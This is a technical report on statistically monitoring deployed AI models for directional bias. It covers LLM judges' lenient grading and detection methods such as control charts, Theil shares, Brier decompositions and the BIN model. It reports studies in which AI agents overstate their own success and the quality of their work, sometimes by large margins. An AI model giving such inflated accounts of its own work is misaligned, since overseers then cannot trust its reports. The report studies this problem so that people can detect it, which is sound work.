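# Sequential monitoring for directional bias in the judgments of deployed AI models

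## What does it mean for a model's judgments to be biased in one direction?

Sequential monitoring for directional bias means checking, while cases are still arriving, whether a deployed AI model has begun to rate them mostly too high or mostly too low. Organisations use such models to score risks, grade essays and estimate whether a piece of the model's own work will succeed. Many of today's monitoring methods descend from the first control chart, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs sketched in 1924. A control chart is a plot for telling the ordinary variation of a manufacturing process from variation with a specific cause.

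### Judgments, references and signed errors

A judgment is a score, rating or probability that a deployed model gives to a case, and the case may be its own work. The reference is the value against which an operator compares the judgment: an outcome, an expert's rating or another measurement that the operator trusts. The signed error is the difference between them:

signed error = judgment − reference

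Metrologists subtract in the same order. The international vocabulary kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. A positive signed error therefore means the judgment was too high.

Whether it is more dangerous for a model to judge too high or too low depends on what it is judging. If a model gives a case a risk of 0.7 and an expert gives it 0.5, the signed error is +0.2, and over-rating the risk wastes somebody's time. An error of −0.2 means the model under-rated the risk, which can let a dangerous case through. When a model assesses itself, positive errors are usually the more dangerous ones, because they mean it is overconfident. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this sign convention for AI agents, subtracting the score an agent achieved from the score it predicted for itself. In *Agentic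 Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, a mean signed error of +0.55.

Over many cases the signed errors have a mean and a scatter. Directional bias is a mean that differs from zero, or from a baseline that the operator has accepted. Noise is the scatter around the mean, and its standard deviation is sigma. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony explains the pair with people guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. They all guess too short, and the average shortfall is the bias. They also disagree with one another, and that spread is the noise. (Guess minus actual time comes out negative here, although the guessers are optimists, so the sign alone does not reveal who is being hopeful.)

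Metrology has the same division. JCGM defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably, with an expected value generally assumed to be zero. JCGM reserves the word "bias" for an *estimate* of systematic error. This report uses the word more loosely, but the difference between the error and its estimate matters in practice because an operator never observes the true mean, only an average over the cases that somebody has checked.

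The rest of this report uses the example of a model that scores the risk of 100 cases a day on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert audits 10 of them, picked at random, and gives each a reference rating on the same scale. At first the signed errors have a mean of 0 and a sigma of 0.20. Later the mean falls to −0.10 while sigma stays the same. The standardised shift, delta, is the size of the change divided by sigma, which here is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. This is a small shift. If the errors follow a bell curve, 31% of them are still positive after it, and no single audited case looks odd.

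### What directional bias is not

A model can be inaccurate without being biased in one direction. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), the language model Llama 3.1 70B graded student essays from 1 to 5. For content, with the full rubric in the prompt, its mean signed error was +0.02 and its mean absolute error (the average size of an error, ignoring sign) was 0.72. The grades were often wrong, but the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. For grammar, with a different collection of essays and a shorter prompt, the mean signed error was −1.04 and the mean absolute error was 1.06. These two figures are nearly equal in size, which means that almost all of the error was in the same direction.

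Conversely, a model can rank cases usefully and still score them all too low. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared twelve models on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same correlation with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53), but on average Llama scored 30 points above the humans and Sonnet 189 below. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so anyone choosing between these two models by correlation would have missed the largest difference between them. Agents' self-assessments showed a similar pattern in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), where stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate but was still useful for ranking cases. Squared error doesn't show direction either, because squaring removes the sign. *Knowledge without Wisdom*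 (2026) had to fit additional models to signed errors to recover whether language models over-rated or under-rated.

The mean signed error can be near zero even when a model's judgments are biased in opposite directions at the two ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examined three language models on a clinical scale from 0 to 5. The models scored too high where the true score was 0 or 1 and too low where it was 4 or 5. Errors like these can cancel out when averaged over all cases, even though severe cases are consistently under-rated. An operator who mainly cares about severe cases should compute the mean signed error for those cases separately.

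In everyday talk about AI, "bias" usually means unfairness to a social group. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish statistical bias from legal bias. Statistical bias distorts results systematically, whereas random error "balances out on the average". Legal bias includes treating a person less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Neither implies the other. Suppose a model over-rates the risk of one group by 0.10 and under-rates that of an equally large group by 0.10. Its mean signed error is zero, but it treats the groups very differently. A model that scores everybody 0.10 too low has a directional bias, but its error is the same for every group. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the statistical view does not cover the full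 range of risks, so monitoring the overall mean does not replace a fairness check.

An offset that the operator knows about and accepts is not a reason for alarm. If a model always scores 0.05 too high, the operator can subtract 0.05, or leave the scores alone and remember the offset when reading them. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such offsets from small sets of human-graded essays and correcting for them. The baseline is the mean signed error that the operator treats as normal, and monitoring tests for departures from it. In the running example the baseline is 0. Some offsets change with the quality of the work, and subtracting a single number cannot correct them. Sunkavalli found that models marked strong essays down relative to weak ones on two of four English essay sets, showed no such pattern on the third, and showed the reverse on the fourth.

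### Why direction matters for decisions

Suppose the operator adds up the day's 100 scores to estimate the total risk coming in. If the errors are independent, noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 per score gives the total a standard deviation of only 2, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. A mean error of −0.10 lowers the total by 10 every day. The difference widens with more cases, because the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of cases, while the effect of bias grows in proportion to the number. Asking the model about each case several times and averaging the answers does not fix this. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made scores more stable but left the bias in place.

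Thresholds do more harm. Say the operator sends every case scored 0.50 or above to a human reviewer, and that half of the cases are dangerous, with a reference of 0.70, while the other half are harmless, with a reference of 0.30. With bell-curve errors the results before and after the shift are these:

| | Mean error 0 | Mean error −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases that go unreviewed | 16% | 31% |
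| Harmless cases sent to review | 16% | 7% |
| All cases handled correctly | 84% | 81% |

Overall accuracy drops by three points, which few people would notice on a dashboard, but the number of missed dangerous cases nearly doubles. The reviewers receive fewer cases, and a smaller share of those turn out to be harmless, so the model seems to them to have improved.

Real models have produced much larger effects than this invented one. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found that 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failing scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the average offset with 100 human-scored essays cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. The correction therefore removed most of the directional bias but left many errors.

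### Steps and ramps

Drift is a change in directional bias over time. In a step, the mean moves all at once, as it might when a provider replaces one model version with another. For example, Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a ramp, the mean moves gradually. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changes that can alter a deployed system's behaviour, including shifting prompts, a changing population of users and new material in the document collections a model retrieves from. Any of these could happen gradually.

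In the running example, a step and a ramp of 0.005 a day end at the same place:

| Days since the change began | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error, step | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Mean signed error, ramp | 0 | −0.005 | −0.025 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Five days into the ramp, delta is only 0.125, far too small to detect with 50 audited cases. The ramp does less harm than the step early on, but by day 20 it has still lowered the summed risk scores by 105 points, compared with 200 for the step.

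### Why the problem is sequential

Ten audited cases provide little evidence about whether a model is biased. Their average error has a standard deviation of 0.20 / √10, or about 0.063, so even an unbiased model will have an average error of −0.10 or lower on about one day in eighteen. Thirty days of audits would show whether the model is biased, but by then it will have scored 3,000 cases. The operator therefore checks every day, but a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one within 30 days.

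The operator also does not know when a change will come. Averaging all the errors since launch dilutes a recent bias with earlier unbiased days. For example, after 90 days at a mean of 0 and 10 days at −0.10, the expected average is −0.01. Averaging only the latest few days avoids this, but the result is noisier. Xie frames the task as a standard change-detection problem. Each interaction yields a monitored score, and the scores follow one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The operator raises an alarm the first time a statistic computed from the scores so far crosses a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

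Measuring that trade requires a few definitions. The process is in control while the mean signed error stays at its baseline, even if the model is quite inaccurate. An alarm raised while the process is in control is a false alarm. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a page of statistical software documentation, defines the average run length (ARL) as the number of observations expected before an alarm. ARL0, the ARL while the process is in control, should be large, and ARL1, the ARL counted from a shift, should be small. In the running example, both count only audited cases, and the model scores ten cases for every one audited.

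The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a single audited error lies more than three sigmas, or 0.60, from the baseline. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, another software guide, gives an ARL0 of about 370 for bell-curve errors, which at ten audits a day is a false alarm every 37 days on average. After the mean falls to −0.10, the rule takes an average of 155 audited cases to raise an alarm, and in those 15 or 16 days the model scores about 1,550 cases. Narrowing the limits to two sigmas cuts ARL1 to 14 cases, but it also cuts ARL0 to 22. That is a false alarm roughly every other day, and most operators would soon stop reading the alarms.

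These figures are averages, and individual waiting times vary widely. Even with an ARL0 of 370, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 audited cases is 24%. The greater weakness of both rules is that they treat each audited case separately, so a long run of slightly low scores never triggers an alarm.

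## How large is the directional bias measured in current models?

The running example assumes a bias of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but researchers have often measured larger biases. Agents' estimates of their own chances of success are commonly too high by 0.2 to 0.4. When models rate the quality of a text, the bias tends to be smaller relative to the scale, and its direction is less predictable.

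### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually span several files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. The reference was the actual result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers asked for estimates before, during and after the attempt. In a further version, the second agent had to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate. The mean signed errors were these:

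| When the agent gives its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeed) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeed) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | +0.35 | +0.77 | +0.37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +0.32 | +0.65 | +0.31 |
| Halfway through | +0.28 | +0.58 | +0.10 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +0.12 | +0.45 | −0.10 |
| After the attempt | +0.39 | +0.55 | +0.34 |
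| After the attempt, looking for bugs | +0.26 | +0.40 | +0.20 |

All but one of these figures are positive. Gemini's +0.77 comes from an average predicted success rate of 99% before any work had started. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3.

Prompting the agents to look for bugs lowered the bias by 0.13 to 0.15. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for successful attempts (0.11) as for failed ones (0.12), so the new prompt made the agent less confident but no better at spotting failures. Subtracting a constant from its estimates would have had about the same effect. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed attempts, as an operator would want, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Rewording a prompt can therefore change the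 bias by more than the shift in the running example.

It would be reassuring if overconfidence disappeared as models improved. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found this only in part. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with general capability, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend. (The researchers switched off hidden reasoning here, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its "prediction".)

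Models also remained overconfident after seeing their own failures. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, with a dollar for success and a dollar's penalty for failure. Half of the tasks were beyond the model's ability, and it saw the result of each contract it accepted. By the ninth contract, every model still predicted an average success rate above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half of the contracts, but its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. A monitor based only on those probabilities would have missed most of the improvement in its decisions.

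Small models may have a larger directional bias. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on 100 command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. The mean signed error was +0.13 for GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, compared with +0.22 for Tmax-9B and +0.38 for Qwen3.5-9B, both small models.

The difficulty of benchmark tasks could explain all these results, because an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has far more room to guess too high than too low. Suvarna and colleagues also ran a harder set of 89 tasks, which gives some evidence against this explanation. Tmax-9B's success rate was 55% on the first set and 32% on the second, but its overconfidence rose only from 0.22 to 0.24 because its predictions fell almost as much as its success rate.

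The objection is stronger against *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their working time. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs from compiled versions, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. These scores were compared with the percentage of hidden tests the work passed. Both agents scored themselves 20 points too high on average, and their scores were only weakly related to their test results.

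Newer models erred in different directions. GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself, and gave some runs scores in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This may be mainly because its work was better, rather than because it rated itself more strictly. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and overrated itself by 20 points, which puts its typical self-score at about 85. Opus 5 passed 97%, and gave itself 86 on two of its best runs. If an agent always gives itself about 85, it will go from overrating to underrating itself as its work improves. The comparison is loose, since the researchers asked Opus 4.8 for its score within the task and Opus 5 in a separate message afterwards. On one run that went badly wrong, though, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70 when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

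A judgment that is too high can be pessimistic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them and compared the forecasts with the measured times. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were typically about three times too long, so it underrated its speed even though it overrated its work.

### How the bias changes during a task

Robots and long-running agents have to judge their progress as they go. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including recent ones from the GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5 families, as agents in a simulated home on 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread. The simulator's record of which requirements the agent had met served as the reference.

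All eight models overestimated how much of a task they had completed, by smaller amounts early on and by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points late in the task. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bias grows because progress becomes harder to check. At the start an agent has usually met none of the requirements, so the model can easily and correctly report no progress. Later the agent has met some requirements but not others, and can undo those it has met. In one run a simulated fault made the agent drop its bread, and the model took the empty hand to mean that the bread had been eaten. Overestimates of the *final* outcome shrank instead. These forecasts started near complete success and fell towards the true result, but were still too high when the task ended. Very short runs do not contribute to every stage, so the stages do not cover exactly the same tasks.

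Results for software agents are mixed. Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every action on 499 software repairs, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. But all three models in the table above became less confident during the attempt. The studies used different models, tasks, and judges. Barkan's models assessed themselves, while Kaddour's second agent reviewed another agent's partial work and was prompted to consider signs of confusion.

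Kaddour and colleagues found that average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Like them, I would not read the falling estimates as a sign of growing insight.

Claude Opus 4.5 looked unbiased at some point after the halfway mark of a task only because its falling confidence happened to cross its success rate. An operator who wants comparable numbers should therefore ask for the model's confidence at the same point in every task.

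### Ratings of risk and quality

Models are often too generous when rating other systems' work as well. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain why some kinds of merchant are riskier than others for a payment network. The same five models then graded all the explanations on a 10-point scale. The study compared their grades with the average grade from 26 payment-industry experts, who did not know which model had written each explanation. Its +0.46 therefore describes judgments of the quality of writing about risk, not an error in risk scores.

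That figure is the average amount by which the judges' grades exceeded the experts'. The difference was positive for 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author, and hiding the authors' names from the judges reduced the average only to +0.43. The judges varied most when grading themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for itself were 1.14 points above the experts' and Grok 4's were 1.03 above, while GPT-5.1's were 0.01 below. The experts graded only five sets of explanations, so 0.46 is a rough figure.

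The measured bias depends heavily on the choice of reference. Wang and colleagues also compared each judge with the average of the other four, and by that measure GPT-5.1 marked its own work 0.33 points too low. These differences always add up to zero across the judges, so they cannot reveal generosity that all the judges share. An operator who used a panel of models as the reference would have missed the 0.46.

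In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four model judges rated responses to 1,000 mental-health conversations on seven qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings by three experts with psychiatric training were the reference. The judges had a positive bias, meaning they rated responses higher than the experts did, in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality. The bias ranged from −0.14, for o4-mini on informativeness, to +0.82, for GPT-4o on empathy. All four judges overrated empathy by at least 0.58. A single average across qualities would partly hide that o4-mini was lenient on empathy but slightly severe on informativeness.

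The biases for safety were +0.12 to +0.25, but they could not have reached +0.3 because the experts' own average was about 4.7 out of 5. With an average of 4.97, o4-mini could hardly become more lenient on these cases, so a monitor would need cases with worse responses to detect any further upward drift.

Some model judges show almost no directional bias. When rating how well a response understood the user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a mean signed error of +0.03, even though its errors had a standard deviation of about one point. The Llama content grades described earlier were similar. Other essay graders were too harsh, some by a wide margin. Model judges are often generous, but not always, so a monitor should test for bias in both directions. The judges in these two studies are no longer their makers' latest models, so an operator should measure the bias of the model in use.

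### Which biases would be easy to detect?

A bias is easy to detect when it is large compared with the noise. Few of these papers report sigma for the signed errors, but some give enough information to calculate it, because the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus sigma squared. Kaddour and colleagues report a Brier score (the mean squared error of probability estimates) of 0.65 for Gemini's estimates after the attempt. The bias is 0.55, so sigma squared is 0.65 − 0.55², or about 0.35, and sigma is 0.59. If the baseline were zero, delta would be 0.55 / 0.59 = 0.93.

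The table applies the same calculation to other results. Its last column gives the number of audited cases at which the bias is twice the standard error of the average signed error. This is a rough guide for a single check and doesn't account for the false alarms from repeated checks.

| Judgment | Bias or change | Sigma | Delta | Audited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on empathy, scale 1 to 5 (Badawi and colleagues) | +0.82 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 5 |
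| Gemini 3 Pro on its success, after the attempt (Kaddour and colleagues) | +0.55 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 on its success, before the attempt (Suvarna and colleagues) | +0.13 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, change when told to look for bugs (Kaddour and colleagues) | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 59 |
| o4-mini on informativeness, scale 1 to 5 (Badawi and colleagues) | −0.14 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 160 |

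The mental-health rows depend on the published mean squared errors being averages over individual responses, as their size suggests. The calculation isn't possible for the merchant study because it doesn't report the spread of the signed errors, only how much the experts disagreed with one another and how much a judge's grades varied when it graded the same items again.

In the running example, the largest biases would show up in the first day's audit of ten cases. A change of prompt moves GPT-5.2-Codex's mean error by 0.13, but that shift would take about six days of audits to detect.

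Bias is hard to detect in these studies partly because the reference is a yes-or-no outcome. A prediction of success is compared with either 0 or 1, so even a sensible prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 or 0.7. Sigma is therefore around 0.5, compared with 0.20 for the expert ratings in the running example. Distinguishing a bias of −0.10 from noise would take 16 audited cases with those ratings and about 100 with yes-or-no outcomes.

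### Evidence of bias and evidence of drift

Most of these studies found that a model was biased on a certain set of cases at one point in time, but did not measure whether the bias was changing. For example, an agent that always overestimates its success by 0.55 has a severe directional bias but no drift.

Showing drift would require measuring the same deployed system repeatedly over weeks or months, with comparable cases and a fixed reference. None of the studies above did this. The changes during a task aren't evidence of drift, because the same pattern can recur in every task while the monthly average stays the same.

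Comparisons between model versions come closer. Self-scores were about 20 points too high with Claude Opus 4.8 and typically more than 10 points too low with Opus 5. The two Claude Sonnet versions described earlier also scored the same essays very differently. These differences suggest how much bias might shift when an operator replaces a model. They do not show how often bias changes while the model's name stays the same, or whether it changes suddenly or gradually. Because these comparisons give no measured rate of drift, an operator choosing which shift to watch for has to start from the size of error that would do harm.

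## How is directional bias separated from other kinds of error?

The estimates of sigma above relied on the fact that mean squared error equals squared bias plus sigma squared. The proof is short. Write b for the mean signed error. Each signed error e is b plus a remainder, e − b, and squaring it gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)²

Now average over all the cases. The first term stays b². The middle term vanishes, because the remainders average zero. The last term averages sigma squared, which leaves

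mean squared error = b² + sigma²

This holds for any set of errors, bell-curve or not. In the running example, the mean squared error after the shift is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05. A model with no bias and a sigma of 0.224 has the same mean squared error, but it makes different mistakes:

| | Biased model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | −0.10 | 0 |
| Sigma | 0.20 | 0.224 |
| Mean squared error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
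| Average error in a day's total of 100 scores | −10 | 0 |
| Dangerous cases that go unreviewed | 31% | 19% |
| Harmless cases sent to review | 7% | 19% |
| All cases handled correctly | 81% | 81% |

Bias and noise also have different remedies. Adding 0.10 to every score cuts the biased model's mean squared error to 0.04, but adding a constant cannot improve the noisy model. Averaging several independent judgments of each case would help only the noisy model. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), on combining forecasts from different people, recommends removing any bias before combining the forecasts.

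### Theil's bias, variance and covariance shares

The econometrician Henri Theil split squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (mean judgment − mean reference)² + (s_J − s_R)² + 2(1 − r) s_J s_R

Here s_J and s_R are the standard deviations of the judgments and the references, and r is the correlation between judgments and references. Dividing each part by the mean squared error gives three shares that add up to 1. *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, a teaching guide from The Economics Network, describes the bias share as reflecting a difference in averages, the variance share a difference in spread, and the covariance share the remaining unsystematic error. Ideally the covariance share is close to 1.

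In a sample printout from the software company Estima, 14 monthly forecasts have a mean error of 2.47 and a mean squared error of 6.27, so bias accounts for 2.47² / 6.27, or 97%, of the squared error. The mean absolute error is also 2.47, which means every forecast missed in the same direction.

A good forecast should vary less than the thing it predicts, because nobody can foresee all of the variation, but the variance share counts this difference as error. The economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold therefore preferred another split, which keeps the bias share but replaces the other two parts with (s_J − r s_R)² and (1 − r²) s_R². Dividing these by the mean squared error gives the regression share and the disturbance share. The regression share is error that the operator could remove by rescaling the scores, and the disturbance share is what would remain.

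Suppose again that half of the cases in the running example have a reference of 0.70 and the other half have a reference of 0.30. The standard deviation is then 0.20 for the references and 0.28 for the model's scores, and the correlation between the two is 0.71.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Bias share | 0% | 20% |
| Variance share | 17% | 14% |
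| Covariance share | 83% | 66% |
| Regression share (alternative split) | 50% | 40% |
| Disturbance share (alternative split) | 50% | 40% |

The regression share of 50% means that moving every score halfway towards the average would have halved the squared error even before the shift. In weather forecasting, Yang (2015) showed that when forecasts correlate only weakly with outcomes, squared error favours smoother forecasts, even after removing the difference in means. A model's squared error can therefore improve simply because the model has started giving everything a middling score.

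All the other shares fell after the shift, although only the bias had changed. An operator should therefore track the amounts as well as the shares. The bias share also has no sign, so the operator needs the mean signed error to see the direction of the bias. Theil's U statistics, which software often prints beside the shares, give no information about bias.

### Probabilities and the Brier score

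For probabilities of yes-or-no events, the usual split is one that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating the terms starts with grouping the cases by stated probability and finding how often the event happened in each group. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that frequency so, despite the name, a perfectly reliable forecaster scores 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the outcomes.

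In Siegert's derivation, replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its group improves the Brier score by the reliability term. Then replacing all these adjusted forecasts with the overall frequency worsens the score by the resolution term. The score of this constant forecast is the uncertainty term. Zhu and Ebert point out in training material for weather forecasters that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot add resolution.

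Reliability does not separate directional bias from other miscalibration, however. Take two agents that each attempt 100 tasks and predict their own success:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, of which 70% succeed | predicts 0.9 | predicts 0.9 |
| 50 tasks, of which 30% succeed | predicts 0.5 | predicts 0.1 |
| Reliability | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
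| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean signed error | +0.20 | 0 |

The two agents have the same value for every term of Murphy's split, but their errors differ in direction. Agent A is too optimistic by 0.20 in every group, while Agent B is too optimistic about the easier tasks and too pessimistic about the harder ones. Only Agent B has *calibration in the large*, which means that its average stated probability matches the overall frequency. The algebra that opened this section also splits reliability into the squared mean signed error plus the variance of the gaps across groups. Reliability is 0.04 for both agents, but it is all squared bias for Agent A and all variance for Agent B. Expected calibration error, a popular alternative, averages the absolute gaps, so it would also rate the two agents equally.

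A monitor for directional bias must measure the bias that forecasters sometimes remove before their analysis. In a study of European summer temperatures, Siegert first subtracted a warm bias of 0.64 degrees, because people often regard such a bias as trivial and easy to remove. Removing it is reasonable when judging a fixed forecasting system.

The reliability term is also hard to estimate from a small audit. Models state many different probabilities, so an operator has to group them into bins, and the observed frequency in a small bin depends partly on chance. With 100 audited cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected reliability term of about 0.017. A directional bias of 0.10 adds only 0.01. The mean signed error avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

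### The BIN model

Murphy's split does not show whether a forecaster lacks information or reacts to irrelevant information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, proposed the BIN model, which separates the two. They explain it with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss should answer 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. These answers vary because of the forecaster's information, and they average 0.25, the correct probability before either toss.

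Suppose the forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The answers are now 0 and 0.6, and their average of 0.30 is too high, which is bias. If the forecaster instead hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the answers are again 0 and 0.5. Their average is right, but they are unrelated to the outcome, which makes the error noise.

In the general model, each event has a hidden strength Z*, which is normally distributed with variance 1, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from Z, an imperfect reading of Z*.

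- Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*.
- Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect foresight.
- Noise is the variance of Z minus the information.

The stated probability is Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. On a plot of observed frequencies against stated probabilities, bias moves the points up or down, while noise changes their slope. In BIN, overconfidence like Agent B's therefore counts as noise.

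Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups of forecasters at once and estimate how much each component contributes to the difference in their Brier scores. The contributions depend on the order in which the components are changed, so the method averages over all six orders. They applied it to forecasts by thousands of participants in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. Noise was the largest problem. Eliminating noise would have cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by roughly half, while eliminating bias would have cut them by about a quarter. Training designed to reduce bias improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

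These results assume that the hidden quantities follow bell curves, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that events are independent of one another. In simulations, moderate departures from the bell curves and from independence made the results only slightly less accurate. The results also assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If forecasters knew of them, they would correct for them, and an analyst could not tell from the data what they had corrected.

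Before fitting the model, Satopää and colleagues recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. An operator who monitors probabilities needs a similar rule, because an overconfident agent's signed errors cancel out if half of the questions ask whether a task will succeed and half ask whether it will fail.

BIN's bias differs from mean signed error, which noise alone can raise when events are rare. Forecasts of rare events have more room to err upwards than downwards. For untrained individuals in the tournament, the estimated bias was 0.46 and the noise 0.91, and about 19% of the events happened. With these values, the model gives an average forecast of 38%, a mean signed error of +0.19. With the bias set to zero and the noise unchanged, the average forecast would still be 26%. A positive mean signed error on rare events therefore shows that the judgments are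 too high on average, but not whether bias or noise is the cause.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied BIN to language models. They trained five copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each with a different scoring rule as its reward, and tested them on 965 further questions. Two of the copies had almost the same Brier score, 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 for the original model. The first improved mainly by using more information, while noise reduction contributed much more to the second's improvement than to the first's. This difference persisted when they retrained both copies from other random seeds, though the study covers only one base model and one set of questions.

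Turtel and colleagues suggest choosing between such models based on how people will use the forecasts. A noisy but unbiased forecaster can serve well if people average its repeated forecasts, but a steadier one is better if they act on each forecast separately. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, which supports the first point.

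For a deployed model, BIN is better suited to diagnosis than to raising alarms. The tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, usually with more than 50 forecasters in each group. A monitor that waited for a batch that large would be slow.

### Why accuracy is a poor detector of bias

Bias makes a model less accurate, but a small bias barely changes the squared error, so an operator who monitors only accuracy could miss it. For example, if a model's errors on two cases are +0.15 and −0.15, a shift of −0.10 changes them to +0.05 and −0.25. One judgment improves and the other worsens, so the average squared error rises only from 0.0225 to 0.0325, while the average signed error moves from 0 to −0.10.

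How much this slows detection depends on the noise in each measure. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero, and then the mean shifts by delta standard deviations.

1. The signed error has a standard deviation of sigma, so its standardised shift is delta.
2. The squared error averages sigma² before the shift and sigma² (1 + delta²) after it, a rise of delta² sigma².
3. For a bell curve centred on zero, the squared error has a standard deviation of √2 sigma². Its standardised shift is therefore delta² / √2.
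4. The number of cases needed to distinguish a shift from noise is proportional to one over the square of the standardised shift. That is 1 / delta² for the signed error and 2 / delta⁴ for the squared error.

Dividing the second by the first shows that the accuracy monitor needs 2 / delta² times as many cases. This factor is 8 in the running example, where delta is 0.5, and 200 when delta is 0.1.

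The next table gives the number of audited cases needed for the expected change to equal two standard errors, the rough guide used earlier. The last column applies if the operator only counts how many cases the model put on the right side of the review threshold.

| Fall in the mean signed error | Delta | Signed error | Squared error | Share of cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 51 |
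| 0.10 | 0.5 | 16 | 128 | about 630 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 400 | 80,000 | about 366,000 |

At ten audits a day, detecting the shift of 0.10 would take two days with the signed error, 13 days with the squared error and about nine weeks with the share of correct decisions. Detecting the smallest shift with the squared error would take 22 years.

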